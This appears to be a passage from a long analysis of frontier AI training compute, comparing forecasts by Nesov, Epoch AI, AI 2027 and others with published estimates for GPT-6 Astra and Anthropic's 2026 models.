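The estimated effect of a delay assumes that the largest site keeps growing by 3.3x a year, so a company that opens its site late has the capacity its rivals had earlier. At that rate, Abilene's delay of four or five months reduced capacity by a factor of about 1.5. For training across sites, the table pairs Abilene with Fairwater Atlanta, and Colossus 2 with Colossus 1.

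With the definition of a run fixed, the other six effects multiply to about 270. Hardly any pair of forecasters will differ that much, because they would have to take opposite extremes on every assumption. If each range is an 80% interval and the errors are independent, the combined interval is

exp √(Σ (ln r)²) ≈ 12

where r is the effect of each assumption. So a forecaster who knows the planned size of a site and little else should expect an uncertainty of roughly a factor of 12 from the lowest plausible figure to the highest.

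The errors partly depend on each other. A company is less likely to tie up a whole site for nine months than for three, which makes the largest totals less likely. Number format and utilisation also offset each other. In its projection of model counts, Epoch AI notes that its starting speed for the H100, about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, could mean 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation or 8-bit at 25%.

Epoch ranked the assumptions differently in its own sensitivity analysis of that projection. It found that uncertainty about hardware efficiency and run length spanned a factor of 3 to 10, while uncertainty about investment in the largest run spanned a factor of about 300 by 2030. The 300 looks too high, since Epoch's extreme scenarios for 2030 are $30 billion and $1 trillion, only 33 times apart. Epoch also measured how the assumptions affect the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. Run length has little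 effect on that number, but tripling the run length still triples the size of the largest run.

Investment matters less for 2026 and 2027, because companies have already built or started most of the relevant sites. In Epoch's model, "investment" means the cost of the hardware used in the largest run, so it depends on both the size of the site and the cluster share. Since the sites are largely settled, most of the remaining uncertainty about investment comes from the cluster share.

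### From Nesov's 2027 model to Agent-2

Nesov's model for 2027 and Agent-2, the model that OpenBrain finishes training in March 2027 in *AI 2027*, are good to compare because both estimates start from one leading company's chips. Nesov gives 6 × 10^27 FLOP, and Dean gives 2 × 10^28 FLOP for Agent-2. The table converts both to the same units.

| Factor | Nesov | Dean | Dean divided by Nesov |
|---|---|---|---|
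| Company's chips (H100-equivalents) | 3.0 million | 5.3 million | 1.75 |
| Share in use for the run | One third | 36% | 1.08 |
| Length | 3 months | 12 months | 4.0 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Peak speed per H100-equivalent | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s (8-bit) | 1 × 10^15 FLOP/s (16-bit) | 0.5 |
| Total before rounding (FLOP) | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 2.9 |

Dean's forecast uses 30% utilisation in one table and 40% in one chart, but both give totals that round to 2 × 10^28.

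Most of the difference comes from the length of training counted. Nesov counts three months of pretraining, while Dean counts a year of all training, of which pretraining makes up 40%. Agent-2's pretraining alone would take about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, only 15% more than Nesov's model.

That agreement is partly luck. Dean counts 16-bit operations and assumes lower utilisation, which hides the real disagreements over fleet size and how much of it goes to pretraining. Measured in chip-days, Dean gives pretraining about three times as much as Nesov does. Dean's larger fleet accounts for a factor of 1.75. The remaining 1.7 comes from the share of a year's compute that goes to pretraining, which is 14% for Dean and 8% for Nesov.

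The evidence on fleet size falls between the two. With threefold growth from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet would average 4.2 million over the year in which OpenBrain trains Agent-2. There is no comparable evidence on what share of a year's compute goes to pretraining.

The projections also differ in how much networking between sites they require. Nesov's run needs about a million H100-equivalents, which would fit at Abilene or Colossus 2. Dean projects 1.9 million in use for training, more than any single site held in late November, so OpenBrain would have to spread the work across sites. For 2024, Dean accounted for single-site limits, reasoning that OpenAI was unlikely to manage a run on more than about 100,000 H100s because it rented from at least three providers. For later years, Dean takes a percentage of the whole fleet, which is reasonable if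 most of the extra training is RL, because RL tolerates distance better than pretraining does.

### Projections that answer different questions

Other projections for 2027 differ mainly because they estimate different quantities.

| Question | Example for 2027 | FLOP | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could a country do if it tried? | Berg and Ho | 2 × 10^29 | A shortage of chips or power |
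| What could one site do in 100 days? | Lee, on Fairwater in Wisconsin | 1.6 × 10^28 | A smaller or later site |
| What would a company get from a typical share of its chips? | Nesov | 6 × 10^27 | A different fleet or share |
| What will the largest run be? | Epoch's median scenario | Less than 10^28 until 2028 | A larger model in 2027 |
| What would the earlier trend require? | GPT-4 extended at 4–5x a year | 1.6–5 × 10^28 by December | Nothing, because it is only a target |

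A run of 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 2027 would be compatible with the first four rows but would still miss the trend. Berg and Ho's figure is not a forecast, so the absence of a run that size would not refute it.

Berg and Ho's projection pools the private sector's chips, while Lee's uses a single site in Wisconsin. Berg and Ho's 27 million H100-equivalents would complete 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, 12 times Lee's figure. If the Wisconsin site has the 5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects when it is complete, a factor of 5.4 comes from the number of chips, 2 from counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones, and 1.1 from utilisation. None of these differences concerns how training works.

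News coverage can also conflate using more compute than an earlier model with returning to the scaling trend. Transformer reported that Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the original trend, with more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. But a model could easily exceed GPT-4.5 and still fall far short of the trend, which required at least 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

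Forecasters disagree about how long training compute can keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI (2026) still puts the growth of training compute at 5x a year since 2020, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024. If training compute keeps growing faster, the largest runs must use a growing share of the world's chips or last longer. Second and Ho expect companies to reach the limits of both options within a few years. In Epoch's median scenario, spending on the largest run triples every year until 2030, which postpones those limits.

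### What outsiders can check

| Factor | Public evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a record-holding site | Satellite images, permits, company filings | Within 1.3x, 80% of the time |
| Its opening date | The same | Within three months, 80% of the time |
| A company's total chips | Disclosed power, chip sales | 1.25–2.19 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
| Run length | Opening and release dates, which set an upper limit | Often a factor of 2 or more |
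| Number format and utilisation | Technical reports from open developers | Unknown for most closed models |
| Cluster share | Occasional remarks by executives | Unknown for most runs |
| Teacher models and synthetic data | Launch announcements, if they mention them | Usually unknown |

The evidence is weaker for assumptions lower in the table, which include those with the largest effects in the ranking, apart from construction delay. Dean similarly describes the chapters on chip production and on who uses the chips as "uncertain but informed", but doesn't apply that label to the chapter on how a company divides its compute.

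Different kinds of evidence about Colossus 2's power capacity in June 2026 agree closely. The chips in SpaceX's filing implied 946 MW of IT power, while Epoch AI calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW. The projection for February 2027 is less certain, because Epoch expects 1.53 GW of IT power but the building plans provide only about 1.39 GW of cooling. The site would need mobile coolers for the rest.

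Even good estimates go out of date quickly. On 6 November Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. By late November it ranked Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 MW. Some of the increase may come from new chips, since Musk had promised more that autumn. Even so, a projection that used the older figure would already have been about a quarter too low.

Forecasts of capacity have nevertheless been fairly accurate. In December 2025, Lee expected that by the end of 2026 Colossus 2 would be able to do more than twice as many GPT-4-sized training runs a month as Fairwater Atlanta, which could do 23. At GPT-4's utilisation, Colossus 2 could do about 62 a month by late November.

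Gaps in Epoch AI's database are a bigger problem for projections that assume companies will link their sites. Epoch estimates that the database contained only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, although it probably includes nearly all of the largest sites. That is enough to estimate the largest run on one campus, but a run spread over many medium-sized data centers could use chips that the database doesn't include. Epoch also warns that a company may not use a large data center as a single training cluster, even if all its servers are connected.

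### Objections and replies

Estimates of the size of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2026 differ. Nesov estimated three or four gigawatts, while Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expected five or six. When a reader pointed this out, Nesov replied that Patel's estimate includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude, which Anthropic can't use for training, and that another figure Patel gave in the same interview, more than two gigawatts, probably leaves them out.

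The distinction is right, but the correction is surprisingly large. Such chips would have to make up about 45% of the total to reduce it from 5.5 GW to 3 GW, whereas Epoch AI put them at roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Either that share has risen very quickly or Nesov's total is too low. With a total of 5 GW and the same one-third share, the 2027 model would be trained with about 1 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^27.

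Berg and Ho revised an earlier projection by a larger factor. They found that a data center of the size expected around 2028 could train a model about ten times the size that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. They attribute the difference to newer data but don't say which input changed, so readers can't tell whether the two analyses differ in their assumptions about chips, utilisation or the length of the run.

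The argument that limited power will push companies to train across sites has weakened. Epoch AI wrote in its 10 GW study that it knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, and that generating more would require major infrastructure such as a large gas pipeline. By May 2026, xAI had about 1.3 GW of turbines in Southaven for Colossus 2. If companies can power multi-gigawatt campuses this way, they have less reason to link distant ones. Epoch's study also gives a technical reason to prefer a single campus. Training methods designed for linked sites also work on one campus, but a future method that needs much more communication between chips might not work across linked sites.

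## What is known about the models trained in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest training run, is so far the best test of the projections, because a newspaper has published an estimate of its training compute. The only figures for the other leading models of 2026 are upper limits and guesses.

### Nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra

The estimate comes from a New York Times article of October 2026. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version, puts Astra's training at almost 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times GPT-1's total of 1.8 × 10^19. Fifty million times GPT-1's total is 9 × 10^26, so the estimate must lie between that and 10^27. (An English reprint is Oman Observer's *What are data centers doing?* (2026).)

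Bhatia calls the figures estimates because the big AI companies don't disclose how they train their models. The figures most likely come from Epoch AI, since Bhatia's figure for GPT-4 matches Epoch's and the article uses Epoch's index of model capabilities. Whoever made the estimate for Astra probably started from the hardware, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's parameter count or training data, and Epoch's benchmark method doesn't cover reasoning models.

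In late September, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so Epoch knew of no model above 10^27. The summary may have been out of date, because it also listed New Carlisle as the largest data center, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch's own timeline shows Colossus 2 passing a million in June.

The estimate fits what is known about Abilene. Most of Astra's pretraining probably ran on between 100,000 and 200,000 GPUs. At 30% of their 8-bit peak, 100,000 GPUs would complete 10^27 FLOP in 77 days, and 200,000 would take 39 days. Both times would double in 16-bit arithmetic. All of these are believable lengths for a large run. The count of "more than 100,000" has little independent support. *How to Use GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI Model Jensen Huang Called AGI* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also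 used it, but he may have been repeating OpenAI's figure.

Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped", meaning that it sends each token through some of its layers more than once. The usual formula of six FLOP per parameter per token assumes that each parameter is used only once per token, so estimates that rely on it could be too low. Estimates based on hardware don't have this problem.

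OpenAI could have used more compute to train Astra. In the 133 days between the releases of GPT-5.5 and Astra, the buildings in service at Abilene could have completed about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP at 30% of 8-bit peak. If Astra took 10^27 FLOP, it used about a third of that. If OpenAI's fleet was growing threefold during 2026, it had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in mid-June, and 100,000 to 200,000 of Abilene's GPUs made up 9% to 18% of that capacity. Nesov assumed the training cluster could be up to a third of the fleet. The higher projections for OpenAI seem to have overestimated this share, which outsiders can hardly observe.

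### Growth since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 3.47 years before Astra. With 10^27 FLOP for Astra, training compute grew 48-fold in that time, and the yearly rate is

(10^27 / 2.1 × 10^25)^(1/3.47) ≈ 3.0

Errors affect the rate less than the total, but they could still change the conclusion. Even estimates that Epoch labels "Confident" may be off by a factor of three, and this one is unlikely to qualify for that label.

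| Assumption about Astra | FLOP | Growth since GPT-4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the estimate | 3.3 × 10^26 | 16-fold | 2.2x |
| 8-bit operations, counted as half | 5 × 10^26 | 24-fold | 2.5x |
| The estimate | 10^27 | 48-fold | 3.0x |
| Three times the estimate | 3 × 10^27 | 143-fold | 4.2x |

The trend of 4–5x growth per year put the largest training run at 2.6 × 10^27 to 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP in September 2026. The published estimate of Astra's training compute is less than two-fifths of the low end of that range, and Astra arrived eight to thirteen months after the trend passed 10^27 FLOP.

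Growth since the previous record, Grok 4, is slower still. Astra has about twice the training compute of Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier, so growth was about 1.8x a year. Growth since OpenAI's own GPT-4.5 could be between 1.5x and 4x a year, because the hardware estimates for GPT-4.5 are so uncertain.

Some of the projections still did well. Epoch predicted only that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and 10^27 FLOP is nearly twice the highest hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. Nesov's mid-2026 figure for a 2026 model, 1.3 × 10^27, was about a third too high, and his earlier figure, 4 × 10^27, was four times too high. Epoch's May 2025 projection had the first models passing 10^27 around February 2026, and Astra came close to that level seven months later. The RAND question was about exactly this threshold, so its answer would depend on whether a model used 10^27 FLOP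 or nearly 10^27, and no one's estimate is precise enough to tell the two apart.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, may already have passed the threshold. If OpenAI made it by continuing to pretrain the earlier Astra's base model, its cumulative training compute is greater than the earlier model's, and a 10% increase would be enough to pass the threshold.

### Anthropic's upper limit

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Radar Digital reported that he disclosed this in a 4 December post, which published the company's record of pretraining progress in reply to a similar publication by OpenAI (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish added on X that many of the models took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*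 (2026).

Anthropic's figure included RL, according to a forum user who pointed to a later clarification by McCandlish (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). If it had covered only pretraining, it could have been less than half of the total for a model with as much RL as Grok 4.

There is some reason to trust the disclosure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's statement that publishing the figure puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic used the figure to argue for a lower legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expected to affect Anthropic more than most developers, so the disclosure is unlikely to be an attempt to escape regulation.

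But "most" refers to the number of models, so Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's recent models, counts as much as Fable 5.2, the largest. The statement could be true even if every Mythos and Fable model used several times 10^26 FLOP. Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought they probably did, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. On this reading, the models below the limit include some of the Opus 4 series and possibly Opus 5.

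McCandlish said that the smaller runs include models that advanced the frontier, but it is unclear which models these are. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index, compared with 174.6 for Fable 5.1 in August. If training Opus 5.5 took less than 10^26 FLOP, a model with under a tenth of Astra's estimated compute was among the best in the world. The remark is much less surprising if it refers to an Opus model from early in the year.

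The disclosure also leaves unclear whether the compute used to train teacher models is counted. Nesov suggested that Opus 4.8 might get some of its ability from distillation from the pretrained base of Mythos 5. If so, a run below 10^26 FLOP would have depended on a much larger one.

### Nesov's revised estimates

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov changed several inputs at once:

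| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Pretraining by the usual formula (own calculation) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 |

The revised model fits under Anthropic's limit with little room left for RL. Nesov had chosen the earlier size partly to match Anthropic's profit margins on serving its models, and a smaller model at the same price should be more profitable. To match those margins, Nesov now has to assume that Anthropic's chips reach about 40% utilisation when serving users, instead of 60–70%. The lower figure may be right, but Nesov didn't adopt it because of new evidence about serving.

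Nesov assumed, for the sake of argument, that Fable 5, released in June 2026, was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. That would be about 15% of the lowest trend value for June and less than a quarter of Nesov's own projection for a 2026 model.

Nesov now expects Anthropic's next, larger model to be trained with about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, down from 6 × 10^27. The new figure is in 16-bit operations and the old one was in 8-bit, so the like-for-like reduction is about a factor of two.

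### Staying at the frontier below 10^26

Kaplan attributes the small runs to very rapid improvement in algorithms. According to 机器之心, he wrote that this progress now drives most of the growth in capabilities, so a model's total training compute is a much worse indicator of its ability than its pretraining results are. He added that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP for a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research down. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it.

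The first part of Kaplan's account is easy to believe. At Epoch's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 is equivalent to about 6 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of March 2023, although the uncertainty in that rate gives a range of 1.3 × 10^27 to 8 × 10^28. The account is also consistent with the spending figures, since a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

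The prediction about the frontier is harder to accept, since rivals' algorithms improve too. A developer would need methods about two years ahead of a competitor's to match it with a tenth of the compute, at the rate of algorithmic progress Epoch estimates. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but acknowledged that it can't see their data. Fable 5.2 scored slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra on the AECI, 179.4 to 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

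Suppose, using Nesov's numbers, that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the improvements Anthropic found later in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Then 10^26 FLOP would be just enough to reproduce Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 would take more. A developer that kept to the limit would be roughly half a year behind the frontier, even with Anthropic's newest methods.

Some improvements might also not appear in small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little at small scale and more as training compute grows. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If runs stopped growing at 10^26, developers would lose the future progress that comes from applying such methods at larger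 scale. Davidson thinks this makes only a modest difference to how fast research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

### Anthropic delays its next pretraining run

According to 机器之心, Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The company will use the time to do alignment research and protect its model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. Nesov says pretraining will now start in January 2027 and thinks this is the run larger than Fable.

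The delay barely affects the comparison with the trend, which rises by only 17–20% in six weeks. It is more useful for estimating dates. With three months of pretraining, the run would end in April 2027, and RL and safety tests would follow. The April trend is 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Nesov's figure of 1.5 × 10^27 is a quarter of the low end, so an Anthropic model on this schedule would fall far below the trend with or without the delay.

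Anthropic has stronger models than those it sells. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of which scored 186.3 on the AECI. Nesov suspects that even the November model is a new model of roughly Fable's size, trained with better methods, and that the bigger run has not yet begun.

### What the loss curves reveal about compute

Both companies' publications concern pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's test corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

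In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast, with a METR range of four to ten times. Capability scores did not show a matching acceleration.

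It is tempting to read the kink as the moment when OpenAI's training runs began to grow again. The timing fits, since Abilene's second building opened in December 2025. But the curve can't be converted into FLOP, as a simple attempt shows. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, or 0.028 below GPT-4o's. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra the loss fell by another 0.115, about four times as much. Suppose that only compute changed between these models, and that each fall of 0.028 takes the same multiple of compute. The result then depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 one believes (own calculation, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o):

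| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4o's | Implied for GPT-6.2 Astra (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10^25 (from benchmarks, probably too low) | 1.7 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 (lowest hardware estimate) | 3.2 | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| 5.6 × 10^26 (highest hardware estimate) | 15 | 3.5 × 10^31 |

The last figure is absurd, and the middle one is nearly three times the computation the finished Abilene campus could do in 100 days. If either hardware estimate is right, better methods and data must explain much of the recent fall in loss. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods and data.

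Several other things could bend the curve. The test consists of code, so putting more code in the training data would lower the loss without extra compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. Mowshowitz also reports researcher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and notes OpenAI's admission that the test set is small, but doubts that this explains the kink. A drop of this size over several successive models looks real.

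*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives the most mundane explanation for the steep part of the curve. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the base of GPT-5.5, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then scaled up in a few quick steps on chips it already had. gw considers this the default hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the steep part is a one-off, and only some of it reflects bigger runs.

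Loss does not reflect compute spent on RL. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have nearly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to RL. A developer could double a model's total training compute through RL without changing the model's position on the chart.

Anthropic's curve is somewhat more informative about efficiency, though its values can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two companies use different test data. Fable 5.1 had a loss of 0.248 in August, and Opus 5.5, which has a smaller base model than Fable 5.2, reached 0.243 a month later. A smaller model that predicts text better than a larger one from the previous generation probably had better training methods or data. It could also have trained for longer, so the result supports Kaplan's explanation but doesn't prove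 it.

### How far 2026 fell short, and what 2027 would need

The largest run of 2026 with a published estimate used a quarter of the compute of the lowest trend target for December and a tenth of the highest. If nothing larger comes out before the end of the year, the compute of the largest runs will have grown by an average of about 2.8x a year since GPT-4. This is a little below the 3.2–3.4x that Epoch expected once runs stop getting longer, and well below 4x.

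That judgement could still be wrong if the estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra is too low by a factor of three or four, which is possible because its developer has published so little about it, or if one of the unreleased models is much bigger. OpenAI had an internal model in November with a loss of 0.732, well below Astra's, and SpaceXAI has not released Grok 5. Neither model seems likely to close a fourfold gap. OpenAI's lower loss has several possible explanations besides size, and Grok 5 would reach the trend only under generous assumptions about its data and active parameters.

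For 2027, catching up with the old trend and growing at the old rate have become very different goals. Starting from Astra's 10^27 FLOP, the two require:

| Goal for December 2027 | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year from Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at 4–5x a year from Astra | 6–8 × 10^27 | 4–5x |
| Lowest target on the trend from GPT-4 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 8x |
| Highest target on the trend from GPT-4 | 5 × 10^28 | 18x |

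The hardware needed to match the old growth rate in training compute already exists. The whole Abilene campus could complete a large enough training run in 120 to 160 days at 30% utilisation, and a company that linked Abilene to other sites would need less time. Anthropic could also match the old rate from its own lower base. Its training compute would grow 5x if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and its larger successor takes 1.5 × 10^27 about a year later. Catching up with the trend from GPT-4 would take at least three times the compute Abilene can provide in 100 days.

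It is less clear than it was a year ago whether companies will want such runs. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. By making training cheaper, these could make a huge run either unnecessary or more rewarding. Pachocki has also proposed that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Under such a limit, better algorithms would reduce how much pretraining a company could do before it had to stop. Kaplan objects that developers would put the effort into RL instead, so total training compute might keep growing while pretraining runs did not.
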